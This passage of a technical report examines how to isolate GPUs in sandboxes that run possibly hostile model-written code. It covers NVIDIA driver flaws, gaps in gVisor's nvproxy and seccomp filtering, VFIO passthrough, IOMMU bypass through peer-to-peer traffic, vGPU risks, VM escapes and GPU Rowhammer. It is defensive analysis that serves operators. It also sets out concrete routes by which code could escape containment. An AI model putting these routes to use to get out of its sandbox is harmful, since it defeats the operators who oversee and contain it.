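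HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the same totals and places the other 16 flaws, including the only critical one, in NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines. Neither outlet separates Linux from Windows or lists the privileges each flaw requires, so their figures cannot show how many of the 98 a process in a Linux sandbox could reach.

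The number of driver flaws rose from 13 in the May release to 98 in September. AI-driven bug finding is an obvious possible explanation, given how good recent models are at security research, but there is no direct evidence for it here. Neither outlet explains the size of the September release. For the May release, TechRadar names researchers from Seoul National University and the Binarly Research Team among those NVIDIA credited, but does not describe their methods. NVIDIA's record for CVE-2026-24187 lists the discovery source as unknown.

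Part of the rise could also come from how NVIDIA assigns CVE numbers, because one number can cover many errors. In *Reversing NVIDIA’s CVE-2026-24190*, the security company LevelBlue compares the Windows driver before and after the May update. It examined 35 functions, identified 19 security fixes, and attributed changes in 16 functions to CVE-2026-24190 alone. If NVIDIA had begun numbering such fixes separately by September, the count would have risen sharply even with no more errors than before. There is no evidence that it did, but the possibility makes the counts a poor measure of whether the driver is getting safer.

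### What the May fixes changed

LevelBlue's comparison also gives some idea of the errors behind the brief official descriptions. One of the functions it links to CVE-2026-24190 checked a single byte to decide whether an object was safe to use. This did not distinguish an active object from one that the driver was still setting up or had begun to delete. The repaired function checks both conditions. Errors like this are a natural risk when an interface lets programs create, use and delete objects in almost any order.

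CVE-2026-24182 was a simpler mistake. When the driver received certain malformed input, it returned an error without releasing a lock, so any other thread that needed the lock would wait forever. The repaired code releases the lock before returning the error.

LevelBlue also found a new check at the start of 14 functions that handle ioctls, which it describes as authenticating the request. The check compares part of the input with a fixed number. An attacker could read that number from the driver and supply it, so the check looks more like a test of the input's format than proof of who sent it.

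LevelBlue's evidence is weaker than Quarkslab's. LevelBlue did not demonstrate an attack, and because it worked from compiled Windows code, it had to infer what each change was for and which CVE it belonged to. Both CVEs also affect Linux, according to Tenable, but the errors there may take a different form.

### What opening the source changed

Quarkslab could be more specific because NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules in 2022. NVIDIA has recommended these open modules for consumer and server hardware since 2024.

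Outsiders can now read the code that handles each ioctl. The published header files describe the data each command expects, which let Quarkslab send commands without NVIDIA's libraries. gVisor's designers planned to use the same definitions to build their own checks. When NVIDIA releases a fix, anyone can compare the source before and after, which is how Quarkslab could tell that the second fix covered only one function.

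Attackers can make the same comparison and may learn how to exploit a flaw before every operator has upgraded. Operators therefore have reason to install driver updates quickly. Closed code offers only limited protection, as LevelBlue's work on the Windows driver shows.

Other parts of the system remain closed. The user-mode libraries are proprietary, although this matters less for the host's security because an attacker can bypass them. The firmware on the GPU System Processor matters more because it has privileged control of the GPU, and NVIDIA distributes it only in compiled form. GPUs from before the Turing generation of 2018, such as the V100, cannot use the open modules and still depend on the proprietary ones. gVisor's designers noted in 2023 that programs running on the proprietary driver sent it control commands that did not seem to exist in the open version, so a review of the open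 source code may miss part of what those older GPUs expose.

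## Filtering driver calls with gVisor

gVisor supports GPUs through nvproxy, a part of the sentry that receives a program's GPU commands and forwards the ones it recognises to NVIDIA's driver on the host. This limits what the program can ask of the driver. But nvproxy does not replace the driver, so the code that carries out each command still runs in the host's operating-system kernel.

### How nvproxy forwards a command

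Each time a program in the sandbox opens an NVIDIA device file, the sentry gives it a substitute file and opens the real one on the host. Because the sentry opens the real file separately each time, the driver can still keep apart objects created through different control files.

If the program then sends an ioctl, gVisor diverts it to the sentry, which looks up the command number. If nvproxy has no handler for that number, the call fails. Otherwise, the sentry copies the command's data structure from the program's memory into its own.

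Some structures contain pointers to other data. The sentry makes the real call, so the driver would treat each pointer as an address in the sentry's memory. nvproxy therefore also copies the data each one points to and replaces the pointer with the address of that copy. It also replaces the program's file descriptors, the numbers that refer to open files, with those of the matching files on the host. The sentry then sends the ioctl to the host's driver and copies the results back to the program.

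Structures with pointers need their own handlers. If gVisor forwarded a command with a pointer unchanged, a hostile program could choose an address in the sentry's memory for the driver to read or overwrite. One of gVisor's tests checks that it does not register such commands for simple forwarding. *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026) proposes a handler for NVIDIA's profiling tools, which measure how GPU programs perform. One of the tools' commands includes a pointer to a list of operations on the GPU's registers. The handler copies the list into the sentry, rewrites the pointer, makes the call and returns the results.

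Copying also improves security, because once the sentry has its own copy, the program cannot pass a check with harmless values and then change them before the driver reads them.

### Memory outside the sentry's control

A program can ask the driver to let the GPU work directly on the program's own memory. According to gVisor's design proposal, the sentry maps the pages of that memory into its own address space and passes the range to the driver, which pins the pages. The sentry then removes its mapping but keeps the pages reserved until the program frees the driver's object. Until then, the GPU can read and write the pages by DMA without involving the sentry.

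gVisor also has to map the real `/dev/nvidia-uvm` into the program, because the sentry cannot intercept the GPU page faults behind Unified Virtual Memory (UVM). Few programs seem to need managed memory, and the proposal found only one use of it in PyTorch outside test code. But operators cannot simply leave the file out. nixprime, in *Allow nvproxy to be enabled on platform/kvm*, reports that CUDA programs map 2 MB of it even if they never request managed memory. Every CUDA sandbox therefore exposes the managed-memory module.

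### The lists of allowed calls

nvproxy keeps separate lists for each driver version it supports. gVisor's *package nvproxy* divides them into ioctls for the main device files, ioctls for managed memory, control commands and object classes. The developers built the lists by running many GPU programs and recording what they used. An entry therefore means that some ordinary program needs the call, which does not show that the driver handles it safely.

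gVisor exposes only the control file, the files for individual GPUs and the managed-memory file. It leaves out `/dev/nvidia-modeset` and `/dev/nvidia-drm`, which relate to displays and Linux's graphics system. Operators can add graphics and video capabilities to the default compute and utility ones, and gVisor builds its seccomp filter to match. luiscape proposed making profiling a separate capability that even the setting `all` would not include, because profiling can help one container spy on another that uses the same GPU. The change was still under review in late April 2026.

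The lists must match the driver version because NVIDIA may change a command's structure in any release. If a new version moved a pointer, nvproxy might translate the wrong bytes. gVisor's *nvproxy.go* therefore allows only driver versions that the developers know are supported.

This strictness can delay security updates. gVisor supports the driver versions available on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) and drops versions that GKE removes. If NVIDIA's fix for a serious flaw comes in a driver version that gVisor does not yet support, the operator has to wait for gVisor to add support or run GPU code on the vulnerable driver. A flag can make nvproxy apply one version's lists to a different driver, but gVisor does not support this use. On GKE, Google supports only the latest and the default driver for each release, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*.

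The version lists also exclude some older GPUs. Google will not support the V100 or P100 in these sandboxes because they use NVIDIA's proprietary driver.

### Two filters and the gap between them

gVisor enforces its restrictions in two places. The sentry examines the structures it has copied, so it can reject an object class or control command that is not on its list. A seccomp filter limits the system calls that the sentry itself can make to the host. The filter is there in case an attacker takes control of the sentry, because such an attacker could ignore all of the sentry's own checks.

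The seccomp filter checks ioctl numbers, and gVisor adds only those that nvproxy needs to the allowed list. But the object class and control command are in the structure that the call points to, which seccomp cannot read. The filter has to allow `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, for example, because CUDA needs it. An attacker who controls the sentry can then use that ioctl to send any control command, including those nvproxy would block. gVisor's proposal acknowledges that this limits how well seccomp can protect the host from a compromised sentry.

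gVisor's GPU guide is less precise. It says that seccomp blocks the calls needed to attack a driver feature that nvproxy does not implement. This is true if the feature has its own ioctl number. If a program selects the feature inside an allowed ioctl, however, only the sentry can block it.

The sentry's checks have exceptions too. In April 2026, ibondarenko1 reported in *nvproxy* that the sentry forwarded two groups of undocumented control commands without examining the data the program sent with them, which could be up to 1 MB per command. nvproxy had specific handlers for 183 known commands. ibondarenko1 proposed rejecting both undocumented groups.

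A gVisor maintainer agreed that this would reduce the program's access to the driver, but was not sure ordinary CUDA programs would still work. At least one of the groups was still in use with version 525 of the driver. The developers also could not easily write handlers that checked the data, because NVIDIA does not document the commands. In 2023, the designers had warned that new restrictions would be hard to add after launch because they might break existing users' programs.

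### Four flaws, one sandbox

Suppose that an attacker's code is running in a gVisor sandbox with a GPU, and the attacker knows of four flaws.

One kind of flaw is in the host's Linux kernel, in code that an attacker can reach by using namespaces, the feature that gives a container its separate view of the system. The gVisor project uses CVE-2022-0185 as an example. The attack fails because the sentry handles the necessary system calls with its own code, so they never reach the faulty code on the host. Taking over the sentry would not help the attacker, because the sentry's seccomp filter blocks the calls the attack would need. nvproxy does not change either protection.

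Another flaw is in a driver feature that nvproxy does not support. If the feature is behind `/dev/nvidia-modeset`, the sandbox has no such file to open, and seccomp provides a second barrier. If it is an unsupported object class, the only barrier is the sentry, which rejects requests to create the object. The undocumented commands that ibondarenko1 reported would also get past the sentry, unless gVisor has since blocked them.

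An attacker may also know of a flaw in how the host's driver handles a control command that CUDA needs. nvproxy recognises the command, copies its structure and sends it to the driver. gVisor does not stop harmful values that look like valid input, so the attacker may be able to take over the host's kernel, just as from an ordinary container. The remedy is to update the driver.

Quarkslab's attack, described earlier, used an ioctl that maps memory from the driver's main module into UVM. nvproxy has to allow an ioctl that does this, because the proposal lists one among the calls that a minimal CUDA program makes. But the attack also required a memory object that belonged to no GPU, and the sentry could prevent the attack by refusing to create one. It is unclear whether nvproxy does this.

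The last flaw is in the sentry, and the attacker combines it with a driver flaw in a control command that nvproxy normally refuses. The attacker takes over the sentry and sends the command directly to the driver. The seccomp filter allows the command because its ioctl number is on the allowlist, so neither of gVisor's filters protects the host.

This attack is harder because it requires two flaws. The sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors, although the handlers that rewrite pointers use Go's "unsafe" features, which bypass some of that protection. An attacker who already has a flaw in a supported command does not need to attack the sentry, so such flaws are probably the greater concern for most operators.

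### gVisor's own position

gVisor's developers are open about these limits. According to their guide, a sandbox with a GPU retains the "vast majority" of its protection for the host, but gVisor is "much less effective" against flaws in NVIDIA's driver. They tell operators to update the driver promptly whether or not they use gVisor.

gVisor also does not validate DMA buffers, the memory that the GPU reads and writes directly, and adds no hardware isolation of its own. gVisor's *TPU Support*, on the equivalent proxy for Google's own AI chips, gives the underlying reason. gVisor emulates the Linux kernel, which itself has limited control over how an external device isolates memory and schedules work. A complete emulation of Linux would therefore still leave most of the GPU's isolation to other components. Google Cloud warns customers not to use GPU time-sharing, in which workloads take turns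 on one GPU, with these sandboxes because it does not fully isolate them from one another.

The guide argues that gVisor is worth using even though it does not protect against everything, because a GPU program is usually part of a larger application that includes third-party libraries with ordinary flaws. If an attacker uses one of those libraries to attack Linux, gVisor still protects the host. It can also be one layer of a larger security plan.

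This argument is good for a trusted AI application that might contain a vulnerable library. It is weaker for model-written code if the operator assumes the code may be hostile, because a capable attacker can ignore the well-protected parts of Linux and attack the driver directly. gVisor still reduces the number of driver flaws such an attacker can use, but there are no public figures on how large the reduction is.

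### Support for newer set-ups

According to gVisor's guide as of January 2026, nvproxy worked only with the "legacy" mode of NVIDIA's container runtime, in which a hook sets up the GPU. NVIDIA has been moving away from this mode. Its GPU Operator has used the Container Device Interface (CDI) by default since version 25.10.0, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*. The runtime can also generate a CDI description in memory when a container starts.

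a7i, in *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*, explains why newer modes fail. gVisor prepares the host and creates the sandbox's device files only if it finds the legacy hook. Newer modes add the devices to the container's configuration without that hook, so gVisor skips those steps. a7i's draft, from March 2026, would make gVisor also recognise devices listed in the configuration, but the project had not merged it at that time.

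Until gVisor supports these modes, its users depend on the older hook. Neither mode has been consistently safer across the toolkit flaws of 2024 and 2025, so keeping the toolkit up to date matters more than the choice of mode.

gVisor's guide also warns that Kubernetes services other than GKE may not work, because nvproxy has no integration with NVIDIA's device plugin, the component that assigns GPUs to containers. Gardener, an open-source system for managing Kubernetes clusters, nevertheless documents using nvproxy with that plugin, so at least some such set-ups seem to work.

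gVisor does not expose the device files that control Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), NVIDIA's partitioning of one GPU's compute units and memory in hardware. An operator therefore cannot count on MIG to separate gVisor sandboxes that share a GPU. Since Google also advises against time-sharing, the safest arrangement with gVisor is to give each sandbox a whole GPU.

GPU support has progressed further on gVisor's KVM platform, which uses the processor's virtualization features to run the program and intercept its system calls. The original design did not support GPUs on this platform. Weld (2024) asked for that support for performance reasons in *Support for KVM when using nvproxy*. gVisor's guide now lists everything in nvproxy as working there except managed memory, which is unreliable.

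Each UVM mapping has to be at a specific address. On the KVM platform, the sentry must also map the memory at that address, which it may already be using for something else. nixprime found that the 2 MB mapping that every CUDA program makes did not cause a conflict in a small test, but that requests for managed memory sometimes did. gVisor could steer programs away from the addresses the sentry is using, but this would reveal information about the sentry's memory. nixprime thought that unreliable managed memory would probably be unacceptable to anyone running arbitrary GPU programs, which includes operators of sandboxes for model-written code.

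Even on the KVM platform, gVisor differs from a microVM because the program still has no Linux kernel of its own, and nvproxy still sends the program's commands to the driver in the host's kernel.

gVisor has also begun to support RDMA, which lets machines exchange data through their network cards without the usual system calls. This is useful for training a model across several machines. According to gVisor's *RDMA Support*, a second proxy forwards commands to the host's RDMA driver, and the network card can then transfer data directly to and from GPU memory. Enabling it therefore exposes another privileged driver, and the transfers do not pass through the sentry. Google Cloud does not support RDMA in its GPU sandboxes.

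### What it costs in speed

gVisor's guide describes the overhead for GPU work as negligible but gives no measurements. According to Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds no cost, and loading work onto the GPU takes relatively few system calls. A program that makes many small system calls between GPU operations could slow down more.

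The seccomp filter also seems to add little overhead. In a test without a GPU, gVisor (2024) measured the filter's effect on compiling Abseil, a C++ library, and estimated that optimising it could save at most 3.4 seconds.

One slowdown did affect the GPU directly, in copies from the GPU to host memory. On some hosts, Linux gives the sentry unusually large memory pages, which speed up most of its work but slow transfers for which the driver has to pin the memory. *Fixes performance degradation for GPU→CPU pageable transfer bandwidth*, a change to nvproxy proposed in March 2026, makes the sentry use small pages only for the buffers in those transfers.

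Google Cloud says gVisor starts in less than 200 milliseconds and its microVMs in one to two seconds. Each microVM also takes a fixed quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory. However, Google's microVMs do not support GPUs, so customers have to use gVisor to run GPU code in one of these sandboxes.

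## Giving a virtual machine its own GPU

With passthrough, the host gives a physical GPU to one virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver then runs in the virtual machine's operating-system kernel, instead of the host's kernel as it does with containers and gVisor. The IOMMU prevents the GPU from accessing the host's memory.

### How the host hands over the GPU

On Linux, operators usually give a virtual machine its own GPU with VFIO (Virtual Function I/O), a part of the kernel that lets an ordinary process, here the virtual machine monitor, control a physical device. ShadowCurse (2026) describes the procedure in draft documentation for Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor for microVMs.

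The host first has to stop using the GPU. The operator detaches it from NVIDIA's driver and attaches it to `vfio-pci`, a small driver that reserves the device for a virtual machine. Other programs may still have the GPU open. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* names NVIDIA's persistence service and monitoring tools, some of which the operator may have to stop by hand. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, for the company's coding-agent sandboxes, requires a GPU that nothing else is using, which means either a machine without a display or a second GPU.

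The monitor then maps the GPU's control registers and memory into the guest. Most of the guest's accesses go straight to the hardware, so passthrough is nearly as fast as running without a virtual machine.

Next, the host sets up the IOMMU. A guest numbers its memory addresses from zero, wherever the host has stored that memory. The guest's driver gives the GPU these guest addresses, so the monitor has the host fill in an IOMMU table that maps each one to its real location. The IOMMU looks up every DMA request in this table. If a hostile guest programs the GPU to read an address outside the guest's memory, the IOMMU finds no entry for it and blocks the request.

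Finally, the guest starts and loads NVIDIA's driver as a physical machine would. Docker supplies the driver's two kernel modules, built for its own guest kernel. Users have to rebuild the driver bundle after each Docker Sandboxes upgrade. Driver fixes also have to be installed in the guests, since updating the host's driver doesn't update theirs.

### What a driver flaw gives an attacker

Inside a virtual machine, an attack on the driver like Quarkslab's takes over the guest's kernel. The attacker gains everything in that guest, including any credentials the operator put there, but the host's kernel is in separate memory that the flaw does not expose. To get out of the guest, the attacker needs a second flaw, in whatever separates the guest from the host. If a crash leaves the driver's locks held, only that guest's GPU work stops.

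In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) expected their agents to gain full control of the virtual machines they ran in, so they put all containment at a higher level of privilege than the agents. Passthrough applies the same general rule to the GPU driver, because nothing that protects the host depends on the driver behaving properly. The benefit is greatest if each guest runs only one sandbox, since several tenants in the same guest would still share a vulnerable driver.

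Passthrough also lets an attacker who controls the guest's kernel write directly to the GPU's control registers. A program in a container, by contrast, can reach the GPU only through the driver's commands and the memory the driver maps for it.

### Hanging the host and changing the firmware

In *GPU Security*, Marczykowski-Górecki (2024) tested what this access allows on four generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Pascal, Turing, Ampere and Ada). On every GPU tested, a guest could write to the registers that control the PCI Express connection, which links the GPU to the rest of the machine, and stop the GPU from responding until the machine was reset. This locked up one host's kernel and immediately froze another host. An attacker could therefore stop the work of every tenant on the machine without escaping from the guest.

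Marczykowski-Górecki also considered two attacks with lasting effects. A guest might damage the GPU by turning off its overheating protection, or replace the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. Since the Maxwell generation, NVIDIA's GPUs have reserved the sensitive registers for trusted firmware on the GPU itself, and code built permanently into the chip checks that firmware's signature. But the firmware is encrypted, and NVIDIA does not document the relevant hardware. Marczykowski-Górecki concluded that no one could audit the protection in a reasonable time, and noted that attackers had broken slightly older versions of it.

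Replacing the VBIOS would be serious because the change could outlast the sandbox. A reset restarts the GPU and clears most of its working state, but does not rewrite the flash memory that stores the VBIOS. Marczykowski-Górecki warns that altered firmware could use DMA to attack the host or other guests. The IOMMU would still limit the GPU to the current guest's memory, so the most likely victim is the next tenant to use the GPU, because the IOMMU would then give it access to that tenant's memory. A host that takes the GPU back for its own driver could also be at risk. This attack remains theoretical on current GPUs, since the tests demonstrated only the hang.

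A more routine problem is state left on the GPU by a previous guest. Firecracker's *[PCIe] Community Guidelines and Roadmap* (2024) says the host will need to clear a device before attaching it to a virtual machine, to prevent one guest from affecting another.

Integrated GPUs need extra protection because they share more with the host. Ghaf's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin GPU Passthrough to gpu-vm* describes a board whose GPU depends on a separate processor for its clocks, resets and power. The guest must send requests for these through the host, which checks them against a list of permitted settings. If the list were too broad, a guest could switch off clocks that the host needs.

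### Traffic that may avoid the IOMMU

PCI Express devices can also exchange data directly. This peer-to-peer traffic is useful when several GPUs work on one model. If two GPUs share a switch, the switch may deliver a request from one to the other without sending it through the IOMMU. A hostile guest could then use its GPU to reach another tenant's GPU.

A feature called Access Control Services (ACS) can make switches send these requests up to the IOMMU. Linux puts devices that it cannot reliably separate into one IOMMU group. According to ShadowCurse's documentation, the operator must assign all the devices in a group to the same virtual machine, because splitting the group would break the isolation. Guan and colleagues gave each GPU its own group. Peer-to-peer traffic within a single virtual machine does not cross a boundary between tenants. Phoronix's *Cloud Hypervisor 38 Brings Extended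 CPU Affinity, Improved VFIO Device Support* reports that Cloud Hypervisor allows this traffic among all of a guest's passed-through devices.

Address Translation Services (ATS) creates a different weakness by letting a device request translations from the IOMMU in advance, store them, and mark its later requests as already translated. The IOMMU then generally accepts those addresses without looking them up again. A guest cannot normally forge such requests, but altered GPU firmware might be able to. When the host reassigns memory, it also has to make sure the device discards any stored translations for that memory.

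NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, does not use PCI Express, so ACS cannot control it. The cloud company Fly.io faced these issues on ordinary data-centre hardware. In *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, its security engineer, Braun (2025), reports finding NVLink cables that data-centre staff had installed without authorization. A correct IOMMU configuration would not have revealed them, so operators also need to check the physical connections.

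### Escaping through the rest of the virtual machine

An attacker who controls the guest can ignore the GPU and attack the monitor or the host's kernel. Passthrough gives the attacker more code to attack. ShadowCurse's proposed change to Firecracker allows more system calls through the monitor's seccomp filter, because VFIO needs them, and requires Firecracker's optional PCI mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a serious flaw in that mode, an out-of-bounds write that let an attacker with root privileges in the guest crash the monitor. Under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, the attacker might also have been able to run code on the host. Firecracker's default mode was unaffected.

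PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), disclosed in October 2026, is a flaw in the host's Linux kernel. A guest can let the host finish calculating a network packet's checksum and specify where in the packet to write the result. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, a guest could make the host write the checksum over part of the packet's header that the host had already checked. The host then treated a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long and sent out 32 bytes of neighbouring memory with the packet. Researchers built on this to run code as root on the host.

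Passthrough does not protect against the flaw, which does not involve the GPU. A virtual machine with its own GPU is probably exposed if it runs on an unpatched host and uses the common virtio network device, whose packets pass through the host's kernel. A guest without that network path would avoid this attack. AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected.

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that researchers demonstrated the memory leak on the production systems of Vercel, a hosting company, but took full control only of their own lab machines. In the Firecracker demonstration, the monitor ran as root without its usual confinement, so a well-configured service would have been harder to compromise.

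Cybernews' *"New class" of Linux kernel flaws puts cloud at risk* says the attacker needs no privileges, but Clubic says the attacker needs high privileges inside the guest. If Clubic is right, unprivileged model-written code would first have to take over the guest, which it could do through a flaw in the guest's GPU driver. That risk is the main reason to keep updating the driver even after moving it off the host.

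Operators can fix PwnEscape only by patching the host, which usually means restarting it. Finding the flaw took three days and less than $700 in queries to an AI model, with people directing the work. At that price, operators should expect more escapes of this kind.

### What passthrough costs

A host can usually assign its virtual machines more memory in total than it has, because few of them use their full share at once. Passthrough generally prevents this, because the GPU may read or write any part of the guest's memory and ordinary DMA cannot pause while the host finds a missing page. The monitor therefore has to allocate all the guest's memory in advance and keep it in place.

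Firecracker's roadmap discusses ways around this. A virtual IOMMU inside the guest could report to the host which memory the device will use, or the guest could restrict DMA to a fixed buffer and copy data in and out. ShadowCurse's version has no virtual IOMMU and leaves the guest's memory fully allocated. DMA also complicates secret hiding, a separate protection that Firecracker's developers were planning. Secret hiding removes the guest's memory from the host kernel's address space to protect it from speculative-execution attacks.

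Sandbox services often save a snapshot of a virtual machine that has already started and restore copies of it on demand. The monitor cannot read or restore the GPU's internal state, so ShadowCurse's proposal forbids snapshots while a passed-through device is attached. The roadmap suggests restoring the virtual machine first and attaching the GPU afterwards. The proposal supports attaching devices to a running guest, but the guest would still have to set up the GPU and load data into GPU memory.

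According to Google Cloud's *About GPU instances*, Google always stops virtual machines with GPUs when it does maintenance on their host. An urgent fix for a flaw like PwnEscape can therefore interrupt GPU jobs that have been running for hours.

Starting a sandbox also takes longer, because the host has to allocate the memory and the guest has to initialise the GPU. Firecracker's developers worried that even basic PCI Express support would slow start-up, and they would not accept an increase of more than about 5% in start-up time or memory use.

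The largest cost is usually the GPU itself, since each virtual machine takes at least one. *Release 12 "Thebe" is here*, from the microVM company Unikraft, states that a GPU stays assigned to its virtual machine until the machine is deleted, even while the machine is stopped. If an agent spends long periods reading or planning, its expensive GPU sits idle and no other tenant can use it.

### Firecracker's missing GPU support

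These drawbacks help explain why Firecracker, which many sandbox services use, has lacked GPU passthrough. Firecracker emulates only six devices, and *GPU sandboxes*, by Northflank, a cloud company that sells them, describes the lack of passthrough as a deliberate choice to give attackers less code to target.

Firecracker's 2024 roadmap included support for one physical GPU in its minimum goal, but set conditions for accepting it. Amazon's security team would have to approve the change, because a device with access to all the guest's memory alters Firecracker's threat model. Contributors would also have to show how memory oversubscription could eventually be restored. Sharing a GPU between virtual machines was out of scope.

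Firecracker has since added some of the groundwork for GPU passthrough. Version 1.16.0, released in June 2026, includes a preview of attaching virtual PCI devices to a running microVM. ShadowCurse's proposal would add passthrough for physical devices and lists GPUs as one use, although its tests use an NVMe storage drive. The project had not merged it as of 12 June 2026. Operators should check a release's notes for VFIO support before planning a GPU service around it.

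### Cloud Hypervisor, QEMU and Kata Containers

Cloud Hypervisor is the closest alternative to Firecracker. Both are small monitors written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, but Cloud Hypervisor supports PCI passthrough. A 2026 release added support for iommufd, Linux's newer interface for managing IOMMU tables. The same release fixed a use-after-free in the virtual disk code, which shows that a small monitor written in Rust can still have memory errors.

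QEMU supports more hardware and guest systems, but it also emulates more devices that an attacker could target. Guan and colleagues chose it because they needed GPUs, Windows guests and read-only filesystems enforced by the host. They reduced the number of emulated devices where they could, but did not claim to match the security of the virtual machine monitors that cloud providers have hardened.

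Kata Containers runs containers inside virtual machines. It uses a separate monitor to create the virtual machines, so its security depends partly on which monitor the operator chooses. Customers can keep their usual container tools, but Kata needs access to KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux. The operator therefore needs either a physical server or a rented virtual machine that allows nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another).

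Northflank uses Kata with GPU passthrough where KVM is available and gVisor where it is not, with the same interface for both. A driver flaw compromises the guest's kernel under Kata, but with gVisor it compromises the kernel beneath the sandbox. A customer running hostile code therefore needs to know which one a given sandbox uses.

Enabling nested virtualization to support GPU sandboxes may expose a provider's hosts to additional flaws. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a use-after-free in KVM that let an attacker escape from a virtual machine to the host. Nested virtualization runs the faulty code, which most standard virtual machines never use.

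### Fly.io's GPU machines

The commercial service Fly.io normally ran customers' containers in Firecracker but used Cloud Hypervisor for machines with GPUs, according to its 2025 account, *We Were Wrong About GPUs*. Its security team considered a GPU close to the worst device to give a customer, because it combines heavy DMA with programs that the customer controls.

Fly.io put GPUs on dedicated servers so that a customer who escaped from a virtual machine with a GPU would not reach a server running ordinary workloads. This wasted capacity, because each server could accept only as many virtual machines as it had GPUs, and the rest of its hardware was used much less than on Fly.io's other servers.

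Fly.io also paid two outside firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large security assessments. Its account does not include their findings, so the assessments are better evidence that Fly.io was careful than that the design is safe. Braun's later talk covers the main concerns, including peer-to-peer traffic and firmware that persists from one customer to the next.

Driver support would have been simpler for Fly.io with QEMU or a shared Kubernetes cluster. It rejected QEMU because it wanted machines that start in milliseconds. It then spent months trying to make NVIDIA's virtualized GPUs work with Cloud Hypervisor, at one point editing the closed-source drivers by hand so that they would identify Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU. The effort failed, so customers had to take whole GPUs.

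Fly.io believes the business disappointed mainly because most developers wanted to use language models through an API and had no use for their own GPU. Security delayed the product and raised its costs, but the company does not blame it for the outcome.

### Whether cloud providers use passthrough

Some cloud providers use direct passthrough for untrusted workloads. Google Compute Engine gives virtual machines their GPUs by passthrough, according to gVisor's 2023 design proposal, and does so for most workloads, according to Google's current documentation. Google cannot trust the code its customers run, so these workloads count as untrusted. Fly.io also gave its customers GPUs by passthrough. Guan and colleagues write, without citing a source, that cloud providers avoid direct passthrough for untrusted workloads, which is wrong as a general statement.

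The statement is more accurate for services built on minimal microVMs. Guan and colleagues go on to discuss microVM monitors, and Google's microVM sandboxes do not support GPUs. But the lack of GPU support in these services also reflects drawbacks for memory use and snapshots, so it does not show that providers judged passthrough too dangerous.

Google's use of passthrough does not show that it is safe on every server. The largest providers design some of their own hardware for isolation, according to the summary of Braun's talk, while Fly.io had to secure ordinary servers. Guan and colleagues estimate that an attacker using the GPU in their set-up would have to get past the IOMMU, use DMA to gain privileges on the host, and then change its firewall rules to reach the outside network. This would be difficult, assuming the operator has configured the IOMMU groups correctly.

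### vGPU and its manager

NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. Each guest sees a virtual GPU and runs its own NVIDIA driver, much as it would with passthrough. Unlike with passthrough, a host program called the Virtual GPU Manager controls the physical device and serves all the guests. Google uses vGPU to offer fractions of a GPU on its G4 machines, mainly for graphics work.

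An ordinary flaw in the guest's driver still compromises only that guest. But the vGPU manager processes requests from guests that may be hostile, so a flaw in it could expose the host and every tenant on the GPU. vGPU thus brings back much of the problem that passthrough removes, though the manager's interface differs from the one a container can reach.

The critical flaw in NVIDIA's September 2026 release, CVE-2026-47574, is in the Linux manager for its vGPU software and has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Subtracting Security NEXT's figures for the display driver from HardverFokusz.hu's totals leaves 15 other flaws in the vGPU software, 13 of high severity and two of medium severity.

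Neither outlet describes the critical flaw or says whether a guest can trigger it. In version 3 of the standard scoring system, a flaw can score above 9.8 only if it affects something beyond the component that contains it. If NVIDIA used that version, the score is consistent with an escape from a guest to the host, and operators should treat the flaw as one until NVIDIA's details show otherwise.

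A May advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, lists CVE-2026-24200, a use-after-free in the manager that could allow code execution. The vulnerability scored 7.0.

Updating the manager is also harder than updating one guest. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software R595 for Linux with KVM Release Notes*, the manager works only with guest drivers from the same release or certain earlier branches, and an incompatible driver prevents the virtual GPU from loading. An operator who lets customers keep old guest images may therefore have to choose between breaking those images and leaving a vulnerable manager on the host.

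Outsiders have also had less opportunity to examine vGPU than the ordinary driver. gVisor's designers noted in 2023 that NVIDIA's open-source driver lacked support for GPU virtualization. In 2024, NVIDIA engineers proposed an open vGPU manager for Linux (Larabel, 2024, *NVIDIA Publishes Open-Source Linux Driver Code For GPU Virtualization "vGPU" Support*). The proposal was a set of 29 patches offered for comment, built around Nouveau, an open-source driver separate from the one NVIDIA distributes.

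## Attacks that start in GPU memory and reach the host

An attacker can also exploit the GPU's memory chips without sending the driver any malformed commands. A technique called Rowhammer changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Since 2025, researchers have used it on several NVIDIA GPUs, first to corrupt another user's data and later to take over the host. The attack starts from an ordinary GPU program, which a sandbox with GPU access has to allow.

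### How a program changes memory it cannot access

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in a grid of rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing each row. GDDR6, the type of memory on many workstation GPUs, does this every 32 milliseconds. Whenever a program makes the chip open a row, the rows beside it leak slightly faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row flips. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues needed about 13,000 accesses to flip a bit on an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU, when they used a row on one side of the target, or 8,500 when they used the rows on both sides.

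The program never accesses the row that changes, so the page tables that limit its accesses do not protect that row. Memory makers have added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access many decoy rows to hide their use of the rows next to the target.

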